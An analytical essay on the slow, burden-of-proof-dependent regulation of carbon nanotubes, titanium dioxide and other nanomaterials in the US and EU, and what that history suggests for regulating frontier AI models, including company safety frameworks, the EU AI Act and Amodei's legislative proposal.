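In June 2020 two campaign groups, Clean Water Action and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, asked Massachusetts to add carbon nanotubes and nanofibres to its list of toxic substances. Listing would require companies using more than a set amount to report it and plan how to use less, but would not ban the materials. The petition proposed a threshold of 100 grams.

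The state's scientific advisers recommended listing multi-walled tubes, single-walled tubes and nanofibres separately, and treating multi-walled tubes more strictly because of the cancer evidence. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Carbon Nanotube and Carbon Nanofiber Policy Analysis* (2026) supports this and proposes a threshold of one pound (about 454 grams) for multi-walled tubes. The usual threshold for such hazardous substances is 1,000 pounds, which would probably exclude most or all users. In January 2026 the analysis was still a draft awaiting a vote by the state's council.

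Some of the delay came from the state trying to set a reporting threshold without knowing who used the materials, which the reports themselves would show. The institute's staff had to search databases and company websites, starting with about 300 facilities that appeared to handle nanomaterials. They identified eight likely users of nanotubes or nanofibres and 36 possible ones, but often could not tell which type of nanotube a company used or how much.

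### How long each step took

The first six rows cover the steps leading to the EU classification, and their times do not overlap. The other rows cover separate decisions, so their times do not count toward the total.

| Step | Time spent on science | Time spent on procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos comparison (1998) to the Edinburgh experiment (May 2008) | About 10 years | |
| Edinburgh experiment to the two-year inhalation results (October 2016) | 8 years 5 months | |
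| Inhalation results to the end of comments on Germany's proposal (September 2021) | | 4 years 11 months |
| End of comments to the EU committee's opinion (March 2022) | | 6 months |
| Committee's opinion to publication of the law (September 2024) | | 2 years 6 months |
| Publication to the date the classification applied (May 2026) | | 1 year 7 months |
| **Total for the EU classification** | **About 18 years** | **About 9½ years** |
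| US workplace limit, from draft (2010) to final recommendation (April 2013) | | About 3 years |
| IARC review, from its advisers' request (April 2019) to January 2025 | | 5 years 9 months, unfinished |
| Massachusetts petition (June 2020) to the draft analysis (January 2026) | | 5 years 7 months, unfinished |

The division is approximate, because researchers published more animal studies while Germany was preparing its proposal, and NIOSH's measuring methods improved between its draft and final limits.

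For much of the 18 years in the science column, no one had run the necessary experiment. The Edinburgh mouse experiment took only seven days, and toxicologists had been injecting fibres into animals since the 1970s. Nanotubes were scarcer in 1998, but a well-funded laboratory could probably have done a similar test several years before the Edinburgh one. The inhalation study would have been harder to speed up, because it required new equipment, several preliminary studies and two years of exposure.

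The EU's expert committee announced its opinion six months after comments closed. The Commission then took five times as long to publish the law, although it needed no further animal tests.

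## Rules made before the evidence is complete

Officials could regulate carbon nanotubes before the animal studies were finished, and some did. How far they could go depended on who had the burden of proof. When the evidence is incomplete, a product can stay on sale if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but not if the company must first show that it is safe.

### The call for a moratorium

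In March 2002 researchers told a meeting at the EPA that nanoparticles had accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells could take them up. The campaign organisation ETC Group responded in *No Small Matter!* (2002) by urging heads of state to declare, at their Johannesburg summit that August, an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

ETC Group's main complaint was that regulators treated nanoparticles as if they were larger grains of the same substance. In 1999 the FDA had decided that the tiny titanium dioxide particles in sunscreens were a grade of an ingredient it had already reviewed. It said it knew of no evidence of a safety problem, but hardly anyone had looked for such evidence. ETC Group expected companies to seek patents on their particles as novel while arguing that the same particles were too familiar to need new rules.

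The few existing studies disagreed. ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) describes three in which researchers put single-walled carbon nanotubes into animals' windpipes. A Warsaw group thought the nanotubes were unlikely to pose any health risk. NASA researchers found them more toxic than quartz dust, which causes silicosis in miners. DuPont's laboratory found them less toxic than quartz, and their effects seemed to lessen after two months. None of the three studies covered effects beyond 90 days.

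People who agreed that the risks were unknown could still disagree about what to do. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology research centre at Rice University, was stunned to find no toxicology studies devoted to manufactured nanomaterials. She wanted thorough tests, but she kept using sunscreen because diseases caused by particles usually appear in workers after decades of heavy exposure. Banning sunscreens that contain nanomaterials would also have carried a risk, since sunlight is known to cause cancer.

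By 2003 ETC Group wanted laboratories to stop working with manufactured nanoparticles immediately, until governments had adopted safe working practices. It also asked governments to consider extending the halt to products that touch the skin, lungs or gut. Industry objected that nobody could prove the particles safe if laboratories could not test them, and that a ban would drive research underground. ETC Group replied that the halt could be short if scientists agreed on the practices quickly.

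That was a reasonable answer for laboratories, which could have adopted gloves, filters and reporting procedures within months. It works less well for products. ETC Group did not make clear how much evidence would be enough to allow sales, and the evidence on long nanotubes took about 18 years to gather. A moratorium that lasted until toxicologists agreed would have been close to a permanent ban for many materials.

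### Existing law or provisional controls

The view at the other extreme was that governments already had the laws they needed. The European Commission (2008) concluded that current legislation covered the risks of nanomaterials "to a large extent", though details such as weight thresholds might have to change. Laws on chemicals, workplaces and waste apply to a substance whatever the size of its particles, and a special law would have required a definition of nanomaterials that nobody had yet agreed on. GAO reported that British government reviews reached a similar conclusion but warned that some nanomaterials could escape rules that applied only above a certain weight.

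The European Parliament criticised the Commission's review in a 2009 resolution, according to EUbusiness. Later experience with REACH supported the criticism. Matrix Insight reported in 2014 that companies' registration files for nanomaterials did not contain enough evidence to ensure that people and the environment were protected, and that some companies might not be filing at all. The law covered nanomaterials but did not tell companies what to submit. In a public consultation, 68 per cent of respondents called the requirements for nanomaterials unclear and another 18 per cent very unclear.

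The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering proposed a middle course in their 2004 report. *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* (Kalaugher, 2004) reports that Ann Dowling, who chaired their working group, said making a substance in nanoparticle form did not trigger additional testing. The group wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new substances, factories and laboratories to handle them as if they were hazardous, and a full safety assessment before companies used them as ingredients. But it saw no justification for a moratorium on research, given appropriate regulation (Semiconductor Digest, *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research*).

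In its notes on the recommendations, ETC Group asked whether a compulsory safety assessment would amount to a "de facto moratorium", and what would happen to products already on the shelves. For an untested ingredient, the effect could be much the same as a moratorium. But a company could end the restriction on its own product by supplying evidence, while a general moratorium would stop every company until governments lifted it.

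Provisional controls can also do harm. The British group wanted to ban the release of free nanoparticles to clean up pollution until researchers had studied the effects. In the United States, Weixian Zhang of Lehigh University had used iron nanoparticles for this purpose since 2000, at sites contaminated with PCBs, DDT and dioxin. He told Hood that the particles usually neutralised the contaminants within days, while biological methods could take years. A similar American rule would have prevented any harm from the particles, which was uncertain, but it would also have left known poisons in the ground for longer.

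Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution also chose the middle course in 2008. It recommended precaution where there was a plausible reason to expect harm, along with compulsory reporting, an early warning system and a partial revision of REACH. In *The missing link in nanomaterials governance*, Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2009) thought these proposals forceful on risk but doubted that any government could direct the technology closely. One nanomaterial can go into many products, and companies along the supply chain find new uses for it, so a regulator that restricts one use may have little influence over later ones.

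### What the EPA had to prove

American law made the middle course difficult. TSCA divides industrial chemicals into new and existing ones. When the EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce and counted as existing. Companies could generally make any of these without telling the agency, but they had to notify it before making a new one.

In January 2008 the EPA announced that it would use a nanomaterial's "molecular identity", which generally excludes size and shape, to decide whether it was new. Titanium dioxide was already on the list of existing chemicals, so its nanoscale form counted as existing too, even if it behaved differently in the body. Fullerenes counted as new because their carbon atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite or diamond.

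The EPA could order tests on an existing chemical only by issuing a formal rule. It had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and many people or much of the environment would be exposed. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. GAO pointed out in its 2010 report on nanomaterials that the agency would struggle to make either finding, because little was known about the risks and many of the materials had low production volumes.

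The EPA's usual benchmark for a substantial quantity was a million pounds a year (about 450 tonnes), which was a large amount for a nanomaterial. For a material made in smaller amounts, the agency needed some evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would show whether there was a risk. It had trouble requiring tests even for ordinary chemicals, and in about three decades it had done so for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000.

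New chemicals were easier to control, though companies did not have to test them either. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* found in 2005 that companies generally did no testing before notifying the EPA. The EPA predicted a new chemical's toxicity by comparing it with tested chemicals that had similar molecular structures. This method is poorly suited to nanomaterials, whose toxicity also depends on their shape.

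### Nanotubes as new chemicals

The EPA treated each company's carbon nanotubes as a new substance because no company had been able to show that its nanotubes were chemically identical to another's. In 2008 the agency reviewed one manufacturer's nanotubes and could not tell from the company's notice whether they would harm people. It decided that uncontrolled production might present an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer signed consent orders that limited exposure and releases and required some testing.

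The EPA therefore knew too little about both nanotubes and nanoscale titanium dioxide, but nanotubes were the only one of the two it could control without first producing evidence or meeting a volume test. The controls it has used for new nanomaterials include protective gloves, approved respirators and limits on releases to the environment, according to EPA's *Nanotechnology under the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

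A consent order binds only the company that signs it. To extend the conditions to other companies, the EPA used significant new use rules, which require any company planning a use outside those conditions to notify the agency 90 days ahead so that the agency can prohibit or limit it. The EPA issued the first two nanotube rules in June 2009 through a fast procedure that it must abandon if anyone gives notice of an objection. It withdrew them that August, as Denison reported, and proposed them again in November. EPA's *Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes and Single-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rules* (2010) made them final in September 2010, about two years after the consent orders. EPA's *Multi-walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rule* (2011) covered another company's nanotubes.

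Some lawyers thought the EPA could solve the titanium dioxide problem the same way. *Using TSCA for ‘Existing’ Nanomaterials* (2009) argued that the agency could declare the nanoscale form of a listed chemical to be a significant new use. Companies would then have to notify the agency as if the chemical were new, and Congress would not have to change the law.

The EPA adopted the idea and sent a draft rule to the White House budget office in November 2010. Officials there and at other agencies were still reviewing it in June 2014. The EPA later merged the draft with its reporting rule and took no further action on the new-use part, so GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented. The delay also reduced what the rule could legally cover, because a use has to be new when the EPA designates it and companies kept starting new uses during the review. People had already told GAO in 2010 that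 many nanoscale uses were no longer new.

The EPA had also planned in 2010 to require health tests on 15 to 20 nanomaterials, but its 2017 reporting rule requires only existing data.

Pesticide law gave the EPA stronger powers, because a company must register a pesticide before selling it and the agency can demand whatever data it needs. But this review could miss nanomaterials, because the agency's guidelines did not require applicants to say whether an ingredient was nanoscale. Officials told GAO that they had registered at least one pesticide without knowing that it contained nanomaterials. The EPA later began asking for particle sizes, starting with silver products already on the market.

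### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in June 2016. The EPA can now order a company to test a chemical when the agency needs the data to review it, instead of spending years on a rule. The agency must explain why it needs the data, but it doesn't first have to find that the chemical may be dangerous or that companies make a lot of it.

The default for new chemicals also changed. Under the old law, a company could begin production after the review period, normally 90 days, if the EPA did nothing. Now the agency must decide on each new chemical before production starts. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it has more.

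These changes removed the worst of the circularity, but companies still do not have to submit a standard set of tests with each notice. Congress also kept the distinction between new and existing chemicals. Nanoscale titanium dioxide still counts as an existing chemical, so the EPA examines it only if the agency chooses to.

### Notice before sale in Europe

The European Union's rules on cosmetics include requirements specifically for nanomaterials, so a company cannot avoid them by pointing out that the same substance is already sold as larger particles. For most nanoscale ingredients, the company must notify the European Commission six months before selling the product. The notice must give the particle size, the quantity sold each year, the toxicity data and how people are likely to be exposed.

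If the Commission has doubts, it can ask its scientific committee for an opinion and then restrict or ban the ingredient. If it does neither, sales can begin after six months. The company therefore has to supply data but does not have to wait for approval. In March 2024, after reviews of this kind, the Commission banned several nanoscale ingredients, including forms of gold, platinum and copper. The committee had found reasons for concern, and companies had not supplied enough data to address them. Products containing the ingredients could stay on sale until November 2025.

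Colourings, preservatives and sunscreen filters face a stricter rule, because companies may use only those on an approved list. The list includes nanoscale titanium dioxide, which can make up as much as 25 per cent of a sunscreen but is not allowed in sprays that people might inhale. Regulators excluded those sprays because they had good evidence that very little of it passes through healthy skin but were much less sure that inhaling it was safe.

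### Titanium dioxide in food and in powder

Titanium dioxide was also a common food additive, E171, used to whiten sweets, chewing gum and sauces. Up to half of its particles, by number, could be smaller than 100 nanometres. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority found no clear sign of danger but asked for more research. In May 2021, after reviewing the new studies, it said it could no longer consider the additive safe.

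The authority had not shown that E171 causes cancer. Its scientists found that the body absorbs very little of the material but that some can accumulate, and they could not rule out damage to DNA. For a substance that damages DNA, regulators generally assume that even a small dose may carry some risk, so the scientists could not set a safe daily intake. EU law permits an additive only if the available evidence shows no safety concern in the amounts people eat. The Commission withdrew approval of E171 in January 2022 and gave manufacturers until August to stop using it in food.

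Other experts read the evidence differently. In 2023 the committee that advises the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization saw no need to limit how much of the additive people eat. Britain's advisers also thought the European conclusion went further than the data justified. The ban may have removed a harmless ingredient. Even so, it did fairly little harm, because the additive only changed the food's colour and the Commission can approve it again if better studies resolve the doubt.

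The Commission had less success with titanium dioxide powder. In 2019 it decided to classify the powder as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled, if at least 1 per cent of it consisted of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. The main evidence was a 1995 experiment in which rats breathed air containing about 10 milligrams per cubic metre of nanoscale titanium dioxide for two years. Lung tumours developed in 32 of 100 exposed rats and in 1 of 217 rats that breathed clean air.

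Companies challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022 for two reasons. One was that the EU's expert committee had miscalculated the volume of dust in the rats' lungs. If a rat inhales more dust than its lungs can clear, almost any insoluble powder may cause tumours, so the tumours are weak evidence about titanium dioxide itself. The committee therefore had to judge whether the overload was too severe for the study to be reliable. It calculated the volume from the density of separate particles, but the particles had clumped together. If half of a clump is empty space, the dust takes up twice the volume that the committee's method would give, and the overload is worse than it appears.

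The other reason was that the law allows this classification only for a substance with an "intrinsic" capacity to cause cancer. The General Court held that titanium dioxide did not meet that test because the tumours came from the amount of dust in the lungs and the form of the particles. The Court of Justice dismissed appeals by France and the Commission on 1 August 2025, agreeing that the expert committee had left relevant factors out of its assessment of the study. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirms that titanium dioxide powder therefore has no EU-wide classification as a suspected carcinogen.

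The evidence against inhaled powder was arguably stronger, since it included tumours in animals, yet regulators lost that case and kept the food ban. Food law requires them to withdraw an additive when they cannot resolve a serious doubt, so a gap in the evidence counted against the product. Classification law requires them to show that a substance has a particular hazard, using a study they have assessed properly, so a gap counted against the regulator.

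### Who has to prove an AI model safe

AI companies set most of the conditions for releasing their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make biological and other weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. The reasoning was the same as for the E171 ban, but Anthropic kept its product on sale and restricted how people could use it.

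A framework is weaker than a law, however, because the company that writes it also interprets it and can change it. The version OpenAI published in April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so competition could lower the standard for everyone.

The EU's AI Act lets developers release the most capable general-purpose models without prior approval, though they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold. If the Commission needs more information, it can demand access and evaluate the model itself. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission avoids the EPA's old problem because it does not have to show that a model is dangerous before testing it. But people may already be using the model by the time the Commission acts.

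European guidance also addresses whether an updated AI model is new or existing. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so an update does not usually count as a new model. The developer's safety duties continue through every update. This is an improvement on TSCA, which required no notice for nanoscale versions of listed chemicals, but someone still has to detect when an update has changed the risk.

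In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such rules give the public more information about a release without requiring a government to approve it.

| Rule | Before sale or release | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
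| TSCA before 2016, existing chemical | Nothing | Sales continue |
| TSCA before 2016, new chemical | Notice to the EPA | Production can start unless the EPA acts |
| TSCA since 2016, new chemical | A decision by the EPA | The EPA must restrict or prohibit it |
| EU cosmetics, most nanomaterials | Six months' notice, with safety data | Sales can start unless the Commission acts |
| EU food additives | Approval | No approval, or withdrawal |
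| AI companies' own frameworks | The company's tests | The company decides |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction | The model can stay on sale unless the Commission acts |

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants American law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

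The wait would apply to a company's internal use of a model, which release rules don't cover. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but that is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggested for the law. One tester said it took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, so even 60 days might be too short for some tests. As with the EPA's 90-day reviews, the effect of the wait would depend largely on whether the company could go ahead automatically when the time ran out.

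*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or its largest companies, shapes regulation for its own benefit. For example, a compulsory test that cost $10 million would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business, leaving Anthropic with fewer competitors.

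Sacks had made a more specific objection in October to an earlier draft bill by Anthropic. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, a tenth of California's threshold. Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could meet much of this objection with a higher threshold or an exemption for small companies, though an exemption could leave a gap like the one in the EPA's reporting rule.

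The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against expensive tests than against the waiting period. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait while competitors with weaker ones kept working and could catch up, so the rule would probably hurt the leading developers most. Anthropic's stake in the law is a good reason for Congress to have somebody else write the details, but it does not show whether the tests or the delay would reduce the danger.

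Congress would also have to decide what the government must prove before it blocks a training run. If officials had to show that the next model would be dangerous, they would be in the EPA's old position, needing evidence about a model that did not yet exist. If companies had to prove it safe, few could do so with current methods, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest. Applied strictly, that standard would produce the general pause that Amodei opposes. The EPA's nanotube orders suggest a third option, which is for the government to let the work proceed under limits on access and use, and relax them only after the company has run specified tests.

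## Whether the delay did harm, and how AI differs

No one has linked a widespread disease to the nanomaterials that companies began selling around 2000, before anyone understood the risks. AI companies are also selling products whose risks no one yet understands, so people who expect AI to turn out well can point to the nanomaterial record. That record is reassuring only if researchers looked for harm in the right places and waited long enough for it to appear.

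### Illness at a Chinese print plant

The most serious report of harm to people came from a Beijing hospital in 2009. Song, Li and Du described seven previously healthy young women who fell ill after working at a print plant for 5 to 13 months. The women scooped a coating paste by hand into a machine that sprayed it onto polystyrene boards, where it was cured with heat. They worked in a small room that had no ventilation for much of that time, and they sometimes wore cotton gauze masks. All seven developed shortness of breath and fluid around the lungs, and two died. Doctors found inflammation, scarring and granulomas in their tissue.

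The doctors found particles about 30 nanometres wide in the paste and in the women's lungs, and linked the illness to them. Howard, Geraci and Schulte replied on NIOSH's blog, in *Occupational Disease and Nanoparticles*, that the evidence could not show whether the particles were the cause. Nobody had measured how much of the material the women inhaled, and the doctors had not reported what the particles were made of. The paste also contained toluene and other solvents. Fumes from heated plastics can damage the lungs, and paint spraying had made workers seriously ill long before paint contained engineered nanoparticles.

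The Beijing group later identified the particles as silica, which answered one of these objections but did not rule out the fumes or solvents as a cause. A reader of the NIOSH post suggested checking similar plants for milder cases, as NIOSH had done after reports of lung disease among popcorn workers. If workers who sprayed the same solvents without nanoparticles had stayed healthy, the evidence against the particles would have been much stronger.

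Better ventilation would probably have reduced the women's exposure to whatever made them ill. Their employer did not need nanotoxicology research to know that people should not spray chemicals in a closed room, so the deaths are poor evidence that the research lag did harm.

### Twenty-seven studies of people

In *Current state of knowledge on the health effects of engineered nanomaterials*, Schulte, Leso and colleagues (2019) searched for human studies published between 2003 and 2018 on nine of the most widely used nanomaterials. They found 27 studies, including two on the Beijing cases, and concluded that there was limited evidence of harm to workers.

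| Material | Tonnes produced a year | What studies of workers found |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon black | 9.6 million | Lower lung function and signs of inflammation |
| Synthetic amorphous silica | 1.5 million | Signs of oxidative damage |
| Aluminium oxide | 200,000 | No studies of the engineered nanoscale form |
| Barium titanate | 15,000 | No studies |
| Titanium dioxide | 10,000 | Lower lung function, changes in heart rate and signs of inflammation |
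| Cerium dioxide | 10,000 | No studies |
| Zinc oxide | 8,000 | No studies except of welding fumes |
| Carbon nanotubes and nanofibres | 100 to 3,000 | Signs of inflammation and scarring, but no overt disease |
| Silver | 20 | No significant health changes in two workers, possible early heart effects in six others |

Carbon black and silica make up about 98 per cent of this tonnage. More than 90 per cent of the rest is aluminium oxide, barium titanate and cerium dioxide, and no one had studied workers who handled these three as engineered nanomaterials. For barium titanate, Schulte and colleagues found neither a measurement of workers' exposure nor an inhalation study in animals.

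Most of the 27 studies were cross-sectional, meaning researchers examined people once and usually compared them with others who had not handled the material. Such a study can't show whether a difference existed before the exposure, and it misses anyone who had already become ill and left. Many of the differences were in biomarkers, which are substances in blood, breath or sputum that may be early signs of damage. Some of these changes lead to disease, while others are harmless adjustments by the body.

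One of the clearest findings on breathing came from a comparison of 81 men at a carbon black factory with 104 others. The factory workers had lower lung function, but none had abnormally low results and their chest X-rays showed no changes. The factory air contained 14.9 milligrams of carbon black per cubic metre, more than four times the recommended limit. This is evidence that breathing very dusty air can reduce lung function, but we can't infer much from it about low exposure to a newer material.

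### Lung function in the NanoExplore study

The European project NanoExplore measured exposure more carefully than most earlier research. Squillacioti, Garzaro and Guseva Canu (2024) analysed 136 workers at seven sites in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, including some who did not handle nanomaterials. The project placed particle counters near workstations for two to four days. The researchers estimated each worker's exposure over ten years by multiplying the current level by years in the job and assuming background levels for any earlier years.

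The workers also blew into a spirometer, which measures how much air people can breathe out and how fast. The researchers counted a result as low if it fell in the bottom 5 per cent for comparable healthy non-smokers. Fifteen workers had low results for how much air they could breathe out in one second.

Workers with higher estimated exposure were more likely to be among the fifteen, even after the researchers allowed for smoking, age, weight and exercise. They compared workers whose exposure differed by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. When exposure was measured by the number of particles, this gap raised the odds of a low result by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. A factor of 1.7 would turn a 10 per cent chance of a low result into about 16 per cent. When exposure was measured by the surface area of particles likely to settle in the lungs, the factor was 1.8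 to 2.1. Air flow in the middle of the breath showed a similar pattern, but the total volume of air workers could breathe out did not.

The weakest part of the study is its estimate of past exposure, which used a few days of readings to represent as much as a decade. Particle counters also can't distinguish engineered particles from those in exhaust fumes. When Squillacioti and colleagues extended the estimate to 20 years, most of the associations were no longer statistically significant. They had chosen the size of the study to detect changes in biomarkers, not lung function, and they acknowledged that testing so many combinations of measures made chance findings more likely.

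Other small studies mostly point the same way. Researchers who followed 124 nanomaterial workers in Taiwan for six months found that some measures of lung function fell more than in unexposed workers. A study of 53 Chinese workers exposed to printer emissions found no significant effect. Together with the European results, these studies make a modest effect on breathing plausible. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to confirm it.

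### Harm that studies could have missed

Small studies can detect a common change in breathing but not a rare disease. Suppose a disease normally affects 1 in 1,000 workers during a study, and a nanomaterial doubles that risk. Among 136 exposed workers, researchers would expect 0.27 cases and have about a three-in-four chance of seeing none.

The evidence on harm to consumers is mostly an absence of complaints. In 2011 Andrew Shao, of the supplement industry's trade group, said that the FDA had received no reports of harm from nanomaterials in supplements. But companies did not have to label nanomaterials, and people were unlikely to report an ingredient they didn't know they had swallowed, so the lack of reports was not evidence of safety. Michael Hansen of Consumers Union noted in *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products* that virtually no one had studied what happens when people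 eat nanomaterials. Researchers have since studied some of them, including the titanium dioxide in food.

Researchers have looked for illness from carbon nanotubes and found none, but the workers in NIOSH's study had not handled the materials long enough to show whether nanotubes cause cancer. Agnes Kane of Brown University, whose experiments had found asbestos-like effects in rodents, was fairly confident in 2011 that there would be no epidemic of "nanodiseases" in 20 to 40 years, a forecast that can be tested between 2031 and 2051.

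### Maynard's warnings and his later verdict

In 2006 and 2008 Maynard warned that research on nanomaterial risks was too small and too poorly planned to keep pace with the market. By 2023 he was much more positive. Maynard and Dudley (2023) argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology "got it right" and that AI developers were not clearly learning from it.

They gave the credit to early consultation with a wide range of people, many of whom were not nanotechnology experts. This consultation led to partnerships between companies and other groups, agreed standards, and international work through the OECD. To them, AI policy seemed much more closed, because the White House had mainly consulted the heads of AI companies and the Senate had mainly heard from technical experts.

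The openness they praised arose partly because nanotechnology's supporters feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified (GM) crops. Campaigners still held protests, and extremists carried out bomb attacks on nanotechnology researchers. Maynard was also partly judging his own work, because he had co-chaired the government's working group on environmental and health implications before he advised PEN.

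Christopher Bosso, a political scientist who had written a history of pesticide policy, offers some independent support. His *Settling into the midstream* (2016) reviewed nearly 90 papers on how to govern nanotechnology. He found an important difference between nanotechnology and synthetic pesticides such as DDT, whose harms took decades to detect and acknowledge. The government was already paying for research on nanotechnology's possible harms while companies were developing it. It also funded work on the ethical, legal and social issues, which created a network of experts outside industry and government.

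Bosso was less impressed by the law. American agencies were still applying statutes from the 1970s, and he expected no fundamental reform without a crisis. Congress rewrote TSCA as he was finishing the paper, without a nanotechnology disaster forcing it to, but he considered the changes fairly modest. By then most of the federal money for social research on nanotechnology had run out.

A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) gave a less favourable account. He thought people had spent too much time worrying about nanotechnology as a whole and too little finding out which parts were worth worrying about. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. Maynard had made a similar point in 2011, when he called it fruitless to ask how dangerous nanomaterials are in general. A wide consultation can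 therefore waste time if its subject is too broad.

Maynard's two judgements are partly compatible, because scientists can know too little about a product that later proves fairly safe. The earlier warnings may even have helped produce the better outcome, since official spending on risk research grew quickly after 2006.

The judgements are harder to reconcile as explanations. If consultation made nanotechnology safer, it must have changed what companies sold or how people handled it. Maynard and Dudley describe the meetings and institutions but do not show that these reduced anyone's exposure to nanomaterials. Companies also left most of their nanomaterials out of the EPA's voluntary programme, which suggests that years of friendly discussion had a limited effect on what they would disclose. In 2010 Maynard himself, with Graeme Hodge and Diana Bowman, argued that the incentives to develop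 and sell a technology always outpace the incentives to oversee it.

### Why there has been little visible harm

Research prevented some harm. Animal studies of carbon nanotubes, for example, led NIOSH to recommend a workplace exposure limit. But research is probably not the main reason nanomaterials have caused so little visible illness, because scientists had not thoroughly tested most of those on sale.

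Caution probably did more for workers. Schulte and colleagues suggest that worldwide efforts to control exposure have kept it low, although they call this an assumption. Most of the measures were ordinary, such as ventilation and respirators, which work even when nobody knows exactly how a particle does harm. Bosso points out that long experience with asbestos and silica dust was reason enough to limit exposure before anyone had proof that a particular nanomaterial was harmful.

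Nanotechnology's hazards were also milder than some people had feared. Most of the tonnage was not new, because it consisted of carbon black, which has been on sale for more than a century, and amorphous silica, which has been on sale for more than 80 years. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. Some people worried that runaway assemblers would turn everything on Earth into "grey goo", but this danger, the most extreme, never arose.

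The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not work as imagined because their fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and would stick to the atoms they were moving. According to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, nanotechnology succeeded through chemistry instead, using conditions in which particles form or assemble themselves. Preventing grey goo required no regulation, because nobody knew how to make it.

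Slow growth is a weaker explanation. In 2002 a US government agency projected that the nanotechnology market would exceed $1 trillion by 2015, and by Roco's count it did so by 2013. Roco puts average revenue growth at about 25 per cent a year from 2000 to 2020.

But much of the growth came from products that expose people to little loose nanomaterial, such as computer chips and television screens, or that have to pass strict tests. Messenger RNA vaccines carry their active ingredient in lipid nanoparticles that are injected into the body, but these vaccines had to pass clinical trials first. World production of carbon nanotubes, which had some of the most worrying results in animal tests, was still no more than about 3,000 tonnes a year. If loose nanotubes had become as common as carbon black, the same gaps in research could have had much worse consequences. No regulator planned which products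 would succeed, so the good outcome was partly luck.

### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting AI to turn out well can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies sold nanomaterials before scientists understood the risks.
2. This did not cause widespread harm.
3. Companies are now selling AI before researchers understand its risks.
4. AI resembles nanotechnology in the ways that kept the harm small.
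5. Therefore, selling AI early will probably not cause widespread harm.

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the second premise: nobody has found widespread harm so far. Officials relied on a similar absence of evidence in 2010, when Clayton Teague of the NNI's coordination office called the risk "essentially theoretical" and wanted it weighed against economic benefits and jobs. Bosso observes that supporters of synthetic pesticides argued much the same way in 1947, before anyone had measured the long-term damage.

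Even if nanotechnology proves harmless, one good outcome is weak evidence that selling a technology before understanding it is safe. If the practice led to serious harm one time in three, nanotechnology would still have had a two-in-three chance of avoiding serious harm.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that whatever kept nanotechnology's harm small also applies to AI. The likely causes include low exposure, familiar hazards and the commercial success of relatively safe products. AI companies try to get as many people as possible to use their models directly, and some of AI's hazards are unfamiliar. Maynard and Dudley think nanotechnology did well because its developers consulted widely, so AI could do worse if its developers do not.

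### How AI differs from nanotechnology

Private companies pay for most AI development. By the highest estimate, the NNI has received a little over $45 billion since 2001, and *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* puts the mostly private investment in AI at ten times that or more. Public funders could wait decades for results, while investors usually want returns sooner, which gives companies a reason to release products early. This makes AI riskier, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate, because American companies were already spending more than the federal government on nanotechnology research in 2006. Rich companies can also afford more safety work, if they choose to do it or governments require it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI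 research budgets on safety and ethical use.

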